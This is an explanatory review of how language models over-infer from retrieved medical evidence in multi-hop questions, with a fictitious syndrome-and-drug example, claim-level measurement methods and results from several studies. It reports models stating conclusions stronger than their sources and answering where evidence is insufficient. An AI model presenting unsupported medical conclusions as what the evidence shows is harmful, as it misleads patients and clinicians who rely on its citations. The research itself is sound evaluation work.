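# How large language models over-infer from retrieved medical evidence in multi-hop reasoning, and what mitigates it

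## What over-inference is, and how a medical retrieval system reaches an answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer medical questions for patients, nurses and doctors. A model's parametric knowledge, which it learns in training, goes out of date and has no references, so developers often pair the model with a search engine. The search engine fetches passages from guidelines, research abstracts or an encyclopedia, and the model uses them to answer the question. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

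Over-inference occurs when the model states a conclusion that is stronger, more specific or more certain than the retrieved passages support. For example, a passage reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in adults with diabetes, and the model answers that the drug lowers blood pressure in everyone. The passage is accurate and the model has not invented a study. The answer may be true, but a reader who relies on it believes more than the evidence shows. When a question requires combining several facts, the model can over-infer each time it combines them.

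### One question, two answers

A hop is one inference step that links two facts, and a multi-hop question needs at least two hops. *GeneGPT*, a system that connects a language model to genetic databases, gives the example of asking for the function of the gene associated with a given genetic variant. Answering this requires finding the gene and then looking up what it does. The gene is the bridge entity, the intermediate item that the question doesn't name.

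Kim, Abdulle and Wu (2025), in *BioHopR*, write the same structure as a path through a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by typed relations:

side effect → drug that has it → disease that the drug treats

Many drugs share a side effect and many treat several diseases, so a question of this form can have dozens of right answers. Kim and colleagues gave their models no documents, so they were testing parametric knowledge. The precision of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 37.93% on one-hop questions to 14.57% on two-hop ones.

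Some questions look multi-hop but can be answered without combining separate facts. *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA* notes that this was true of many questions in earlier general-domain test sets. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) includes instructions for writing medical exam questions that avoid the problem. The solver must need the intermediate concept, and no direct link between the first and last concepts may give the answer away.

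The following question, about a fictitious syndrome, gene and drug, does need the join: *Which drug acts on the channel made from the gene linked to Halden syndrome?* The steps for answering it are modelled on *MedHopper*, which Taktashov, Biziukova and colleagues (2026) built to answer biomedical questions from Wikipedia.

1. The system turns the question into a search query and compares it with a store of short text chunks (512 characters each in *MedHopper*), ranking them by closeness of meaning.
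2. The search returns a passage on the syndrome: "Children with Halden syndrome carry variants of KVX3, a gene for a nerve-cell channel, more often than healthy children do." Nothing about drugs comes back, because no text about the drug mentions the syndrome.
3. The model reads the passage and extracts the bridge entity, KVX3. *MedHopper* throws out empty replies and category words at this point, since a vague bridge would misdirect the next search.
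4. The system adds KVX3 to a second query. This time the search returns a passage on epilepsy: "Calvoxamide blocks the KVX3 channel and may reduce seizures in adults with focal epilepsy."
5. The model answers: calvoxamide.

In iterative retrieval, the model searches several times and bases later queries on what it has read so far. A search using the question alone could not have found the epilepsy passage. Taktashov and colleagues tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 biomedical questions, and it scored 0.55 with the full procedure and 0.50 with a single search. Their test combines medicine, multiple hops and repeated retrieval, but it checks only whether the final answer matched the key, not whether the passages supported it.

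The two passages support the answer "Calvoxamide". They don't support a longer answer that a model could also write from them: "Calvoxamide, which controls seizures in children with Halden syndrome by blocking the channel that causes them." Neither passage shows that anyone gave the drug to a child with the syndrome, that KVX3 variants cause the syndrome, or even that the syndrome involves seizures. The longer answer also changes "may reduce" to "controls". Citing both passages would make it look well sourced, and further searching may not expose the mistake. *DEEPMED* (2026) describes how a medical search agent can keep "verifying" the same wrong hypothesis.

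If the user had asked what treats Halden syndrome, the two passages would not have answered the question. The right response would have been to abstain, which means either declining to answer or replying that the evidence does not decide the question.

### A definition

Let *q* be the question and *E* the retrieved text. *E* supports a claim when *E* and *q* together are enough to establish it. The model over-infers when *E* supports some claim *c′* but the model asserts a claim *c* that goes beyond *c′* and that *E* does not support.

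In the simplest cases, "goes beyond" means that *c* implies *c′* but *c′* does not imply *c*. For example, "the drug helps everyone" implies "the drug helps adults with diabetes", but the reverse does not hold. "Calvoxamide treats Halden syndrome" is a new claim that the model has built from the passages, not simply a stronger wording of them, because a drug could treat the syndrome without affecting the channel. In both cases, a rough test of whether *E* establishes *c* is whether every passage could be true and the answer false. If the variants in Halden syndrome weaken the channel, a drug that blocks it could make the children worse, and both passages would still be accurate.

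Whether *c* is an over-inference does not depend on whether *c* is true. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a response that recommends a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dL and cites guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force. That guidance excludes people with LDL above 190 mg/dL, so it does not support the recommendation, though a statin may still be the right treatment.

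In the definition above, *E* is everything the system retrieved, which may support a claim even when the answer's quotation does not. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen models to answer questions from heart and diabetes guidelines and to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, with a quotation that supported the aspirin but did not mention the 12 weeks. Details like this were often elsewhere in the text the model had read. When a second model searched that text for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

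### Neighbouring faults

Several other things can go wrong, or seem to, in the same exchange.

| What the system replies about Halden syndrome | What has happened |
|---|---|
| "A 2019 trial of calvoxamide cured 14 children." (No passage mentions a trial.) | Fabricated content |
| "Calvoxamide has no effect on the KVX3 channel." | Contradiction of the source |
| "I found no drug that acts on this channel." (The search never returned the epilepsy passage.) | Retrieval miss |
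| "The passages do not cover this, but from general knowledge, calvoxamide can cause drowsiness." (Suppose it can.) | True answer from parametric knowledge |
| "Calvoxamide controls the seizures of Halden syndrome." | Over-inference |

The reply about drowsiness is acceptable because it correctly states where the fact came from. If the model attributed the same fact to the epilepsy passage, which doesn't support it, that would be over-inference even if the fact is true.

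Published schemes draw these distinctions differently. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) count any misleading medical content as hallucination, including both fabrication and over-inference. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) had models check medical claims against retrieved passages, and classified both invented quotations and outside knowledge as "ungrounded reasoning".

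The term "contradicted" causes the most confusion because studies define it differently. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tells annotators to apply it to statements that overgeneralize beyond the source. Zhang and colleagues apply it only to claims whose quotation states the opposite, and treat overstatements as not fully supported. One study's contradictions may therefore include what another would call over-inference, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

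### Kinds of stretch

A common over-inference is to name a specific disease when the retrieved text mentions only a broader category. In an example from *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), a model must name the disease lovastatin treats. The passage mentions hyperlipidemia, meaning raised fats in the blood, and the model answers "familial hyperlipidemia", an inherited form. This matches the answer key, so the model gets full marks even though the passage doesn't support the more specific answer. Reference texts create many opportunities for this error because they often give only the broader name. *LABEL* (2026) lists conditions in which doctors should avoid a drug but which Wikipedia covers only under a broader disease name, such as coronary thrombosis for the migraine drug sumatriptan and Achilles bursitis for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin.

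A model can over-infer by treating an association as a cause, which Zhang and colleagues call a causal upgrade. For example, a passage may report that people on long-term acid-suppressing drugs break more bones. A model that concludes the drugs weaken bone goes too far, because the people who take them may be older or sicker to begin with.

Models also apply findings from one population to another, as when they use a trial in adults to advise on a child. Zhang and colleagues label this an "unsupported addition", because the quotation doesn't mention the new group. They use "scope inflation" for cases where the model widens the original group, such as by extending a recommendation for diabetic patients to all patients.

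A model can over-infer by stating a tentative claim as certain. For example, a guideline calls a statin "reasonable to consider", and the model answers that the patient should take one. This error is easy to miss in a long reply because every noun in the sentence matches the source.

A model can join two separate links into one conclusion, as with calvoxamide. This kind of over-inference is characteristic of multi-hop questions, and it is the hardest to judge because those questions require joining facts. Huang and colleagues mention the claim that elderly patients need a lower dose of a drug. A reader may be able to derive this only by combining two passages, one linking age to a decline in liver function and the other linking that decline to dose adjustment. The conclusion is sound if the passages also show that the age-related decline is large enough to matter for this drug, which neither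 link establishes by itself. If they do not, the model has supplied the missing premise.

Last, a model can treat a claim as refuted because the retrieved passages don't mention it. For example, the passages list a drug's side effects without mentioning hair loss, and the model replies that the drug does not cause hair loss. Huang and colleagues' description of "inferential overreach" includes this error of treating evidence that does not contradict a claim as if it refuted it.

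### Other names for it

Researchers have not settled on the label "over-inference", and the terms they use describe different parts of the process. "Insufficient context" describes retrieved input that cannot settle the question, whatever the model then does. Rayeed and colleagues object that this term does not distinguish a passage that names the right disease family from one that is no help at all. "Inferential overreach" describes a step in the reasoning, and "unsupported addition" describes a mismatch between a finished sentence and its quotation.

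"Premature closure" comes from the study of doctors' errors, where it means committing to a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, apply the term to models that answer when they should abstain, ask for more detail, refuse or send the patient to urgent care. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on medical questions without retrieved documents. Their results are evidence of how readily models answer, but can't be used to estimate how often models over-infer from retrieved text.

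Categories of error can overlap even within a single scheme. Huang and colleagues' codebook lists changing "may" to "is" both as a failure to comprehend the evidence and as inferential overreach.

### Why inference is not itself the fault

Doctors routinely infer more than their sources state, and they should. Evidence-based medicine, as the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* summarizes it, combines clinical expertise with the best available external evidence. Reading patient records also requires inference. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test built on emergency-department notes, reports that 57% of the diagnoses the notes support never appear in them by name. That figure probably overstates the need for inference, because the test looks for matching words and can count a synonym as absent. Still, a system that only repeated what the notes state would miss many diagnoses. Huang and colleagues also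 score models for inferring too little, which they call "insufficient clinical reasoning". Examples include ignoring an obvious standard of care because no passage states it, or failing to see that 5 mg falls within a range of 5–20 mg.

A paediatric neurologist who read the two Halden passages might reasonably decide that calvoxamide deserves a closer look. She would draw on what she knows about channel disorders and about the child in her clinic, and if asked, she could separate what she had read from what she had concluded. A model that over-infers presents its own conclusion as what the evidence shows, and the reader cannot tell without opening the sources. Zhang and colleagues point out that support is also different from correctness, since a fully supported claim can be wrong because the guideline is out of date, and an unsupported claim can be correct.

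So the model can mention the drug to someone who asks about treating the syndrome, as long as it separates what the drug does from whether it treats the syndrome. It could say, "Calvoxamide blocks the channel that KVX3 encodes. Neither passage reports its use in Halden syndrome, and whether it would help depends on what the variants do to the channel."

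## How over-inference is measured, and how common it is

Measuring over-inference requires comparing a model's output with the evidence it retrieved. Most evaluations of medical RAG omit this comparison. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues) reviewed 157 health care studies from January 2024 to May 2026. In 41 of them (26.1%), researchers checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the output, and in 22 (14.0%) they did so for individual claims, sentences or citations.

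In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, about 15% of Claude Opus 5's claims still had no demonstrated support after a second search of the text it had read. Some of those claims are probably sound. The questions were also easier than multi-hop ones, since each could be answered from a single guideline subsection, so the figure can't be applied to multi-hop questions or to repeated retrieval.

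### Why a matching answer proves little

Many medical tests, including the multi-hop set MedHopQA, have a short answer key, and the simplest way to score them is exact match, which gives 1 point if the model's answer is the same as the key and 0 otherwise. For the question about Halden syndrome, the key would be "calvoxamide". A model gets the point whether it combined the two passages, remembered the drug from training, or guessed. If the scorer extracts only the drug's name, the model still gets the point when it adds that the drug controls seizures in children with the syndrome.

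Exact match compares the answer with the key without checking whether the retrieved text *E* supports it, so it cannot detect over-inference. It can even reward over-inference. If the search never returns the epilepsy passage, a model that replies that the evidence does not settle the question scores 0, while a model that guesses has some chance of scoring 1.

Having doctors grade the answers does not solve this if they grade only for truth. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts make 80,502 judgments about 800 answers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024, each answered 200 questions with and without 16 retrieved passages. Half the questions came from patients and half from a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

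Only 22% of the passages were relevant, meaning that they supported at least part of a statement that a correct answer must contain. GPT-4o cited 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per question. Of the statements it attached to irrelevant passages, 95.2% were correct, compared with 97.1% of those it attached to relevant ones. For Llama, the figures were 85.5% and 93.8%. Grading statements for correctness is therefore a poor way to detect irrelevant citations from a model that knows as much as GPT-4o.

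These numbers don't give a rate of over-inference. A passage that has no bearing on the reference answer may still support the sentence that cites it, and the experts did not check whether a relevant passage supported everything in the sentence. They also had trouble agreeing on factual correctness. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.512, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

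### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual alternative is claim-level checking. The over-inferred answer, written as a full sentence, is "Calvoxamide controls seizures in children with Halden syndrome by blocking the KVX3 channel, which causes them."

1. **Split the answer into claims.** A program or a language model breaks the text into statements that can be true or false on their own. This sentence yields three: calvoxamide blocks the KVX3 channel, it controls seizures in children with the syndrome, and the channel causes those seizures.
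2. **Pair each claim with its evidence.** Here that is the passage on the syndrome and the passage on epilepsy.
3. **Grade the support.** A person, or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output), decides whether the evidence establishes the claim. The epilepsy passage establishes that the drug blocks the channel. Neither passage establishes the other two claims. Many schemes also have grades for partial support and for contradiction.
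4. **Aggregate.** The support rate is the number of fully supported claims divided by the number of claims, in this case 1/3.

The choice made at each step can change the result considerably. Zhang and colleagues treat a whole sentence as one claim, so the calvoxamide sentence is a single, partially supported claim. It scores 0% on a strict count and 100% on a lenient count that accepts partial support. Splitting sentences into smaller claims can lose the link between them, which is a problem for multi-hop answers. If a model writes that a drug blocks a channel "and therefore" treats a disease, a splitter may keep the two claims and drop the "therefore", which is the part that most needs checking.

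The most important choice in measuring over-inference is which text each claim is checked against. A checker can compare a claim with the quotation attached to it, the whole document cited for it, or everything the system retrieved. Only the last comparison matches the definition of over-inference. For a multi-hop claim, the checker should also be given the passages together. If it checks the claim against each passage separately, a sound conclusion that depends on two passages will fail both checks.

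The position of citations can also affect the measured citation rate. GPT-4.1 mini tends to put all its citations at the end of an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that 49.6% of its claims had a citation when each citation covered only the nearest preceding claim, and 86.3% did when a citation could reach back over five claims.

### Fourteen models and their quotations

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen models on questions drawn from four American guidelines, on high blood pressure (2025), cholesterol (2026), diabetes (2026) and the prevention of cardiovascular disease (2019). GPT-4o mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: a request for a fact, a short patient case and a question about how to discuss the matter with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash selected relevant guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models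 answered from the same sections, so differences in search could not affect the comparison. The researchers told the models to answer in two or three short sentences and keep quotations short.

A program then checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting. DeepSeek V4 Flash, now acting as judge, read only the question, the claim and its quotations. It could use the question to work out which patient the claim was about, but not as evidence for the claim.

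Eleven of the fourteen models attached an accurate quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The quotations fully supported a much smaller share of claims, from 13.2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 78.3% for GPT-5 mini.

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and gave accurate quotations for 645 of them (98.0%), but those quotations fully supported only 244 claims (37.1% of the 658). They partly supported another 399, did not support 2, and contradicted none. Of the 401 claims that were partly supported or unsupported, 347 added something that was not in the quotation, and 54 overstated a point that was.

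The second search covered the 345 additions whose quotations gave partial support. The judge model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, and the program confirmed that the passages the judge returned matched the text word for word. This search found full support for 316 claims, which brought the total fully supported to 560, or 85.1%.

| Claude Opus 5's claims | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
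| Its own quotations gave full support | 244 | 37.1% |
| The second search found full support | 316 | 48.0% |
| Overstated the quotation (no second search) | 54 | 8.2% |
| Added a point that remained unsupported | 31 | 4.7% |
| Had no accurate quotation | 13 | 2.0% |
| **Total** | **658** | **100%** |

About three quarters of the claims that failed at first (316 of 414) failed because Opus 5 had quoted the wrong words or too few. A test of different instructions also suggests that poor quoting caused failures. When the researchers asked for a passage that supports every point in the claim, instead of a short passage, the share of claims with full support rose to 54.0%. Part of that rise may be chance, since two repeat runs with the original instructions gave 43.4% and 43.2%, but thirteen of the fourteen models improved.

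The remaining 98 claims are harder to interpret. Thirteen had no accurate quotation, and nobody graded their support. The 54 overstatements are the most likely cases of over-inference, and 40 of them were worded more strongly or with more certainty than the source. But the second search did not cover the overstatements, and some of the stronger wordings may have support elsewhere in the same sections, because guidelines often treat a drug as optional in one paragraph and firmly recommend it for a particular group in the next. The second search also skipped two of the 31 unsupported additions. For the other 29, either the evidence was missing or the search model failed to find it.

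If all 98 claims went beyond the retrieved text, the rate of over-inference would be 14.9%. The true rate could be higher, because the second search could also have counted unsupported claims as supported. The program confirmed that the returned passages were real, but the researchers don't report that anyone checked whether those passages established the claims.

Some other models finished with a smaller share of unsupported claims. GPT-5 mini had support for 92.8% of its claims and GPT-5.4 for 92.7%. Kimi K3 had one of the worst records on its own quotations, at 33.1%, but finished at 88.4%, above Opus 5. A ranking by quotation quality is therefore a poor guide to which models over-infer. The three weakest models finished below 45%, mostly because the second search excluded the many claims they had left without an accurate quotation.

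Overstatement of a quoted source is the narrowest measure here and perhaps the cleanest. Across the fourteen models combined, 420 of 7,049 quoted claims (6.0%) overstated the quotation. The rate ranged from 2.4% for GPT-5.4 mini to 11.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Models inflated strength in 293 cases, widened the population in 115, and turned an association into a cause in only 12. This last error may have been rare because guidelines consist largely of recommendations. Observational studies would contain many more associations that a model could misstate as causes.

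Sentence length explains some of the difference between models. Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3% of its claims of under 25 words, but 28.1% of those of 35 words or more. A longer sentence contains more points, and a single unsupported point means the claim is not fully supported. GPT-5.4 still did better than Opus 5 at every length.

### What experts find when they follow the citations

Expert graders have run a similar check on citations to whole research abstracts. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, describes BioGen, a biomedical task in TREC, which is a series of shared tests of search technology run by the US standards agency NIST. Teams built systems to answer 30 questions based on requests that people outside medicine had sent to the National Library of Medicine. An answer could have up to 250 words,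 and each sentence could cite up to three abstracts from a collection of 26.8 million. The task covers medicine and retrieval, but its designers did not choose the questions to require multi-hop reasoning.

Experts finished grading 17 runs, each made up of one system's answers to the whole set of questions. On average, they found that 63% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. In most of these runs, they rated more than 90% of the answers acceptable, meaning that they answered the question at least in part. The gap was largest in a run that used Llama-3.1-8B, where the experts accepted 93.3% of the answers but found that only 22.6% of the citations supported their sentences.

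An unsupportive citation is ambiguous in the same way as a poor quotation. The system may have over-inferred from the abstract, or it may have written a sound sentence and cited the wrong abstract. The experts also graded each citation separately, so they could have marked down a sentence that two abstracts support only in combination.

A companion task asked systems to find abstracts that contradict a given sentence. The best precision under expert grading was only 8.33%, from the organizers' own baseline. Finding these abstracts matters because a claim can match the abstract cited for it while other studies report the opposite, and checking only the cited sources will miss the conflict.

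SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, audits the web sources that models cite when they answer medical questions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, an LLM judge found that half or more of a model's responses were not fully supported. This figure isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 15%, because it counts whole responses, and one unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail. For example, if each statement independently has a 10% chance of being unsupported, about half of seven-statement responses will contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52).

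### When the judge over-infers too

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead. Of the 157 studies in the review by Zhao and colleagues, 41 used an LLM judge, and 15 of those reported some measure to control its biases. Ninety-four studies used human graders, and 26 of those reported how well the graders agreed.

In BioGen, the measured rate of citation support depended heavily on the grader. Gupta and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 grade the citations. Across the 17 runs that the experts had finished grading, an average of 89% of citations supported their sentences according to the Llama grades, compared with 63% according to the experts. The Llama figure was higher for every run. The Llama grades put the runs in roughly the same order as the experts' grades did, so they have some value for comparing systems, but using them to estimate how many citations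 don't support their sentences would give 11% instead of 37%.

The judge in the guideline test made the opposite kind of error, grading claims more strictly than people did. Zhang and colleagues had two of the paper's authors grade 70 of the judge's cases without seeing its verdicts. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had marked as fully supported, and whenever they disagreed with the judge, they graded the claim more generously. Comparing one sentence with a short quotation is also easier than reading a full abstract, and the judge could answer "partially supported", which Llama 3.3 could not. Even so, the results depended on which model judged. Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims were fully supported 73.5% of the time according to the original judge, but 53.6% according to Grok 4.3.

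Huang and colleagues studied the reasoning behind such verdicts. They took long chatbot answers about mental health and pregnancy that clinicians had marked for errors, split the answers into claims, and retrieved ten passages for each claim. Six models acted as judges, each writing out its reasoning and choosing one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, no evidence or ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the faults in 281 pieces of reasoning per judge. Inferential overreach, in which the judge concludes more than the passages establish, appeared in 6.4% to 22.1% of them, depending on the judge.

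| Judge | Reasoning with inferential overreach | Reasoning traceable to the passages | Clinician-marked errors it refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4% | 100% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.8% | 100% | 22.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 14.2% | 99.3% | 16.3% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 15.7% | 99.3% | 19.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 18.1% | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.1% | 97.5% | 8.1% |

Nearly all of the judges' reasoning used only information from the passages, but the judges drew conclusions that this information did not justify. A support check is meant to catch this error. Requiring the judges to quote their sources would not help much, because the quotations would usually be genuine.

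One claim was that dizziness on standing "is also known as orthostatic hypotension". A clinician had marked this as an error because orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis. When GPT-5.4 read medical reference texts, it refuted the claim, explaining that the condition is a measured fall in blood pressure and dizziness is one possible symptom. When it read web results, it found the claim supported. It cited hospital pages stating that people with the condition may feel dizzy, which describes a symptom of the condition, not another name for it. It also cited one page that loosely put the diagnosis in brackets after the symptom.

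The overreach rates are rough. Five people checked Claude Opus 4.7's labels on 60 pieces of reasoning. They agreed with 79.2% of its labels for the quality of inference, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.45. For whether the reasoning was traceable to the passages, kappa was 0.80. The finding that judges rarely invent evidence is therefore more reliable than any particular rate of overreach, and a rate as low as GPT-5.4's 6.4% could easily be an artefact of labelling.

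The last column of the table is harder to explain. The clinicians marked what was false, while the judges decided what ten passages supported, and a judge can't properly refute a false claim that the passages don't address. With the best of the four search methods tested, only 27% of a sample of passages matched the claim's population and circumstances exactly. For the rest, a judge often has to decide whether a finding about one group applies to another, and may over-infer in doing so.

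GPT-5.4 refuted the same share of the errors at high reasoning effort as at low effort, despite using about eight times as many reasoning tokens. Treating "no evidence" and "ambiguous" as failures raised the share caught to 55.8%, but the clinicians found no error in more than half of the sentences flagged this way.

A judge that overreaches can make a support score too high or too low. The score rises when the judge treats suggestive evidence as proof and passes an over-inferred claim, perhaps because it makes the same inference as the model that wrote the claim. It falls when the judge treats a claim as refuted because the evidence doesn't address it. Huang and colleagues put both errors under one label, so their rates can't be used to correct scores from other studies.

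The effect on a measured rate is easy to work out if the judge's errors are known. Let *p* be the true share of over-inferred claims, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags:

measured rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose that 10% of claims are over-inferred, and that the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The measured rate is 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%, which is close to the true rate, but more than a third of the flagged claims are sound. Now suppose a remedy halves the true rate to 5%. The measured rate falls only to 8.75%, so the remedy appears to remove 30% of over-inference when it has removed 50%. Over-inference seems to affect a minority of claims, at least on easy questions, and in that range even a small rate of false alarms badly distorts the result. A study that has people regrade a sample of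 the judge's verdicts can estimate the judge's detection rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f* and correct for them. Without such a sample, a difference of a few points between two systems is weak evidence that one over-infers less than the other.

### Grading against a checklist

Many recent medical benchmarks use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader model checks an answer against. In HealthBench, doctors wrote the criteria for each conversation. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores drop when an answer gets worse. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from three benchmarks and had another model insert a single error into each, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The thirteen types of error included overconfidence and overgeneralisation. In their example of overgeneralisation, a study shows that a treatment can help people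 with severe treatment-resistant depression, and the answer concludes that it is effective for depression.

On all three benchmarks, the original and damaged answers most often got the same score. Farrow and colleagues counted each pair as 1 when the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when the damaged version scored higher, then took the average. The average would be 1 if the original always scored higher and 0.5 if the two always tied. HealthBench had the highest average, 0.599, but the original scored higher in a majority of its pairs for only three of the thirteen types of error.

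Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. They agreed less about overconfidence, which affects how certain an answer sounds more than what it recommends.

A rubric lists what its writer expects a good answer to contain or a bad one to get wrong. An over-inferring answer can contain everything a good answer should and also draw a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. No criterion covers that conclusion unless the writer foresaw it. Rubrics did better at catching the errors that Farrow and colleagues inserted when a criterion named the fact they had altered. But those errors were meant to be false, and the models had no retrieved documents to over-infer from. A conclusion that is true but unsupported would be even harder to catch with a rubric, because the grader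 usually has no sources to compare it with.

Checking answers claim by claim caught many of the errors that rubric scoring had missed. For 380 HealthBench pairs whose rubric scores had tied, the researchers had a model split the answer into claims, search for evidence on each one and decide whether the evidence supported it. The model picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so it is unclear how many of the flags were false alarms. Systems that check and revise finished answers depend on the same kind of comparison between claims and evidence.

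## How incomplete evidence leads a model to answer anyway

A model can over-infer from a single passage, before it has combined any facts. In the earlier lovastatin example, the page was accurate but mentioned only hyperlipidemia, a broad family of diseases, while the question asked for a specific disease. Models often pick one disease from the family in such cases, where a careful system would give the broad answer, abstain or search further.

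In a multi-hop question, this choice can arise at each hop. If the first Halden passage had mentioned only "a gene for a nerve-cell channel" and the model had filled in KVX3, the second search would have gathered evidence about a gene the model had only guessed.

### When the page names only the family

Rayeed and colleagues call this behaviour CLADE, short for category-level answering from deficient evidence. Their medical test used single steps from a drug to a disease, with facts from the knowledge graph PrimeKG and disease families from MONDO, an ontology (a structured vocabulary that places specific concepts under broader ones). They sorted the drugs' pages into three types:

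- A *named* page gives the exact disease or a synonym.
- A *family-only* page gives only a broader category, at most two levels up.
- A *silent* page gives neither.

Text that names only a disease's family is fairly common. Of 3,444 facts about 574 drugs, Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts together named the exact disease for 22.5% and only its family for 13.3%.

Of the test's 856 questions, 256 came with family-only pages, 300 with named pages and 300 with silent pages. Each question asked which disease a drug treats, or in which disease doctors must not give it. The options were five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". Wherever possible, the wrong diseases were close relatives of the right one, so that the family name could not rule them out. Every model answered each question twice, once with no page (closed-book) and once with a page of up to 1,800 characters. The questions were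 medical but required only one hop, and the researchers supplied the pages, so the models did no searching.

Simply comparing abstention on the two kinds of page would mislead, because the questions differ in difficulty. Before reading anything, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 59.4% of the silent questions and 32.1% of the family-only ones. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compared each question with itself. Let *y* be 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers:

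page effect of a question = *y* with the page − *y* closed-book

Δ = average page effect of family-only questions − average page effect of silent questions

A negative Δ means a family-only page makes the model abstain less than a silent page does. The main analysis uses the 481 questions whose four wrong options were all relatives of the answer, and averages results across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. A silent page raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points and a family-only page by 14.7, so Δ = 14.7 − 28.5 = −13.8 points (95% confidence interval −20.3 to −7.5). Wrong answers made up 7.7 points of this difference and right answers 6.1.

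The family-only page still made the models more cautious than having no page did, but the increase was only about half of what a silent page produced.

| Model | Abstained, silent page | Abstained, family-only page | Wrong, silent page | Wrong, family-only page | Precision, named page | Precision, family-only page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.6% | 9.8% | 50.6% | 55.8% | 84.5% | 38.1% |
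| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 2.5% | 18.1% | 95.0% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 24.4% | 44.7% | 83.7% | 45.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 10.0% | 26.5% | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.6% | 58.6% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 96.0% | 58.4% |

Precision, the share of correct answers among the questions a model chose to answer, was far lower on family-only pages for every model.

The pooled figure obscures differences between models. Δ was −22.1 points for OLMo 2 and −18.2 for Granite, but −1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, which is indistinguishable from zero. Qwen2.5-14B showed no reliable effect either. By this measure, the two Qwen models' large abstention gaps in the table come from the questions, not the pages.

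On the lovastatin question, two models responded differently to the same page. PrimeKG's answer is a rare inherited subtype. OLMo 2 chose that subtype closed-book, with a confidence of 0.95, then switched to a different inherited subtype after reading the page. Qwen2.5-7B abstained closed-book and chose the right subtype after reading it. The page supports neither model's final choice, but only OLMo 2's is marked wrong.

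Some answers counted as wrong are true. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the page mentions only pneumonia, and the answer key lists *Klebsiella* pneumonia. All five models chose some other bacterial pneumonia. Two chose Legionnaires' disease, which moxifloxacin treats but which PrimeKG doesn't list for it. The share of wrong answers is therefore a poor measure of over-inference, and it also leaves out the right answers, which the page doesn't support either. It is also hard to tell how many answers came from the page, because the prompt didn't tell the models to rely on it alone and they answered with only a letter.

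Abstention fell more when the disease family was smaller, perhaps because a narrow category looks more like an answer. It fell by 17 to 18 points for families of up to 20 diseases and by 6.5 points for larger ones, though the 6.5-point estimate is unreliable.

### Changing one name on the page

To isolate the cause, Rayeed and colleagues took 130 questions whose page named the exact disease and made two altered versions of each page. One replaced the disease's name with that of its family, so "familial hyperlipidemia" became "hyperlipidemia". The other deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Neither version contained the answer, and the question and options stayed the same, so any difference in the model's answers came from keeping those sentences with the family name instead of deleting them.

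Across the three mid-sized models, keeping the family name instead of deleting the sentence cut abstention by 17.4 percentage points. Abstention fell in all three models. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 70.0% of questions with the sentence deleted and on 43.8% with the family name kept. For that model, this edit is better evidence than the page-effect comparison, which still uses different facts for the two kinds of page.

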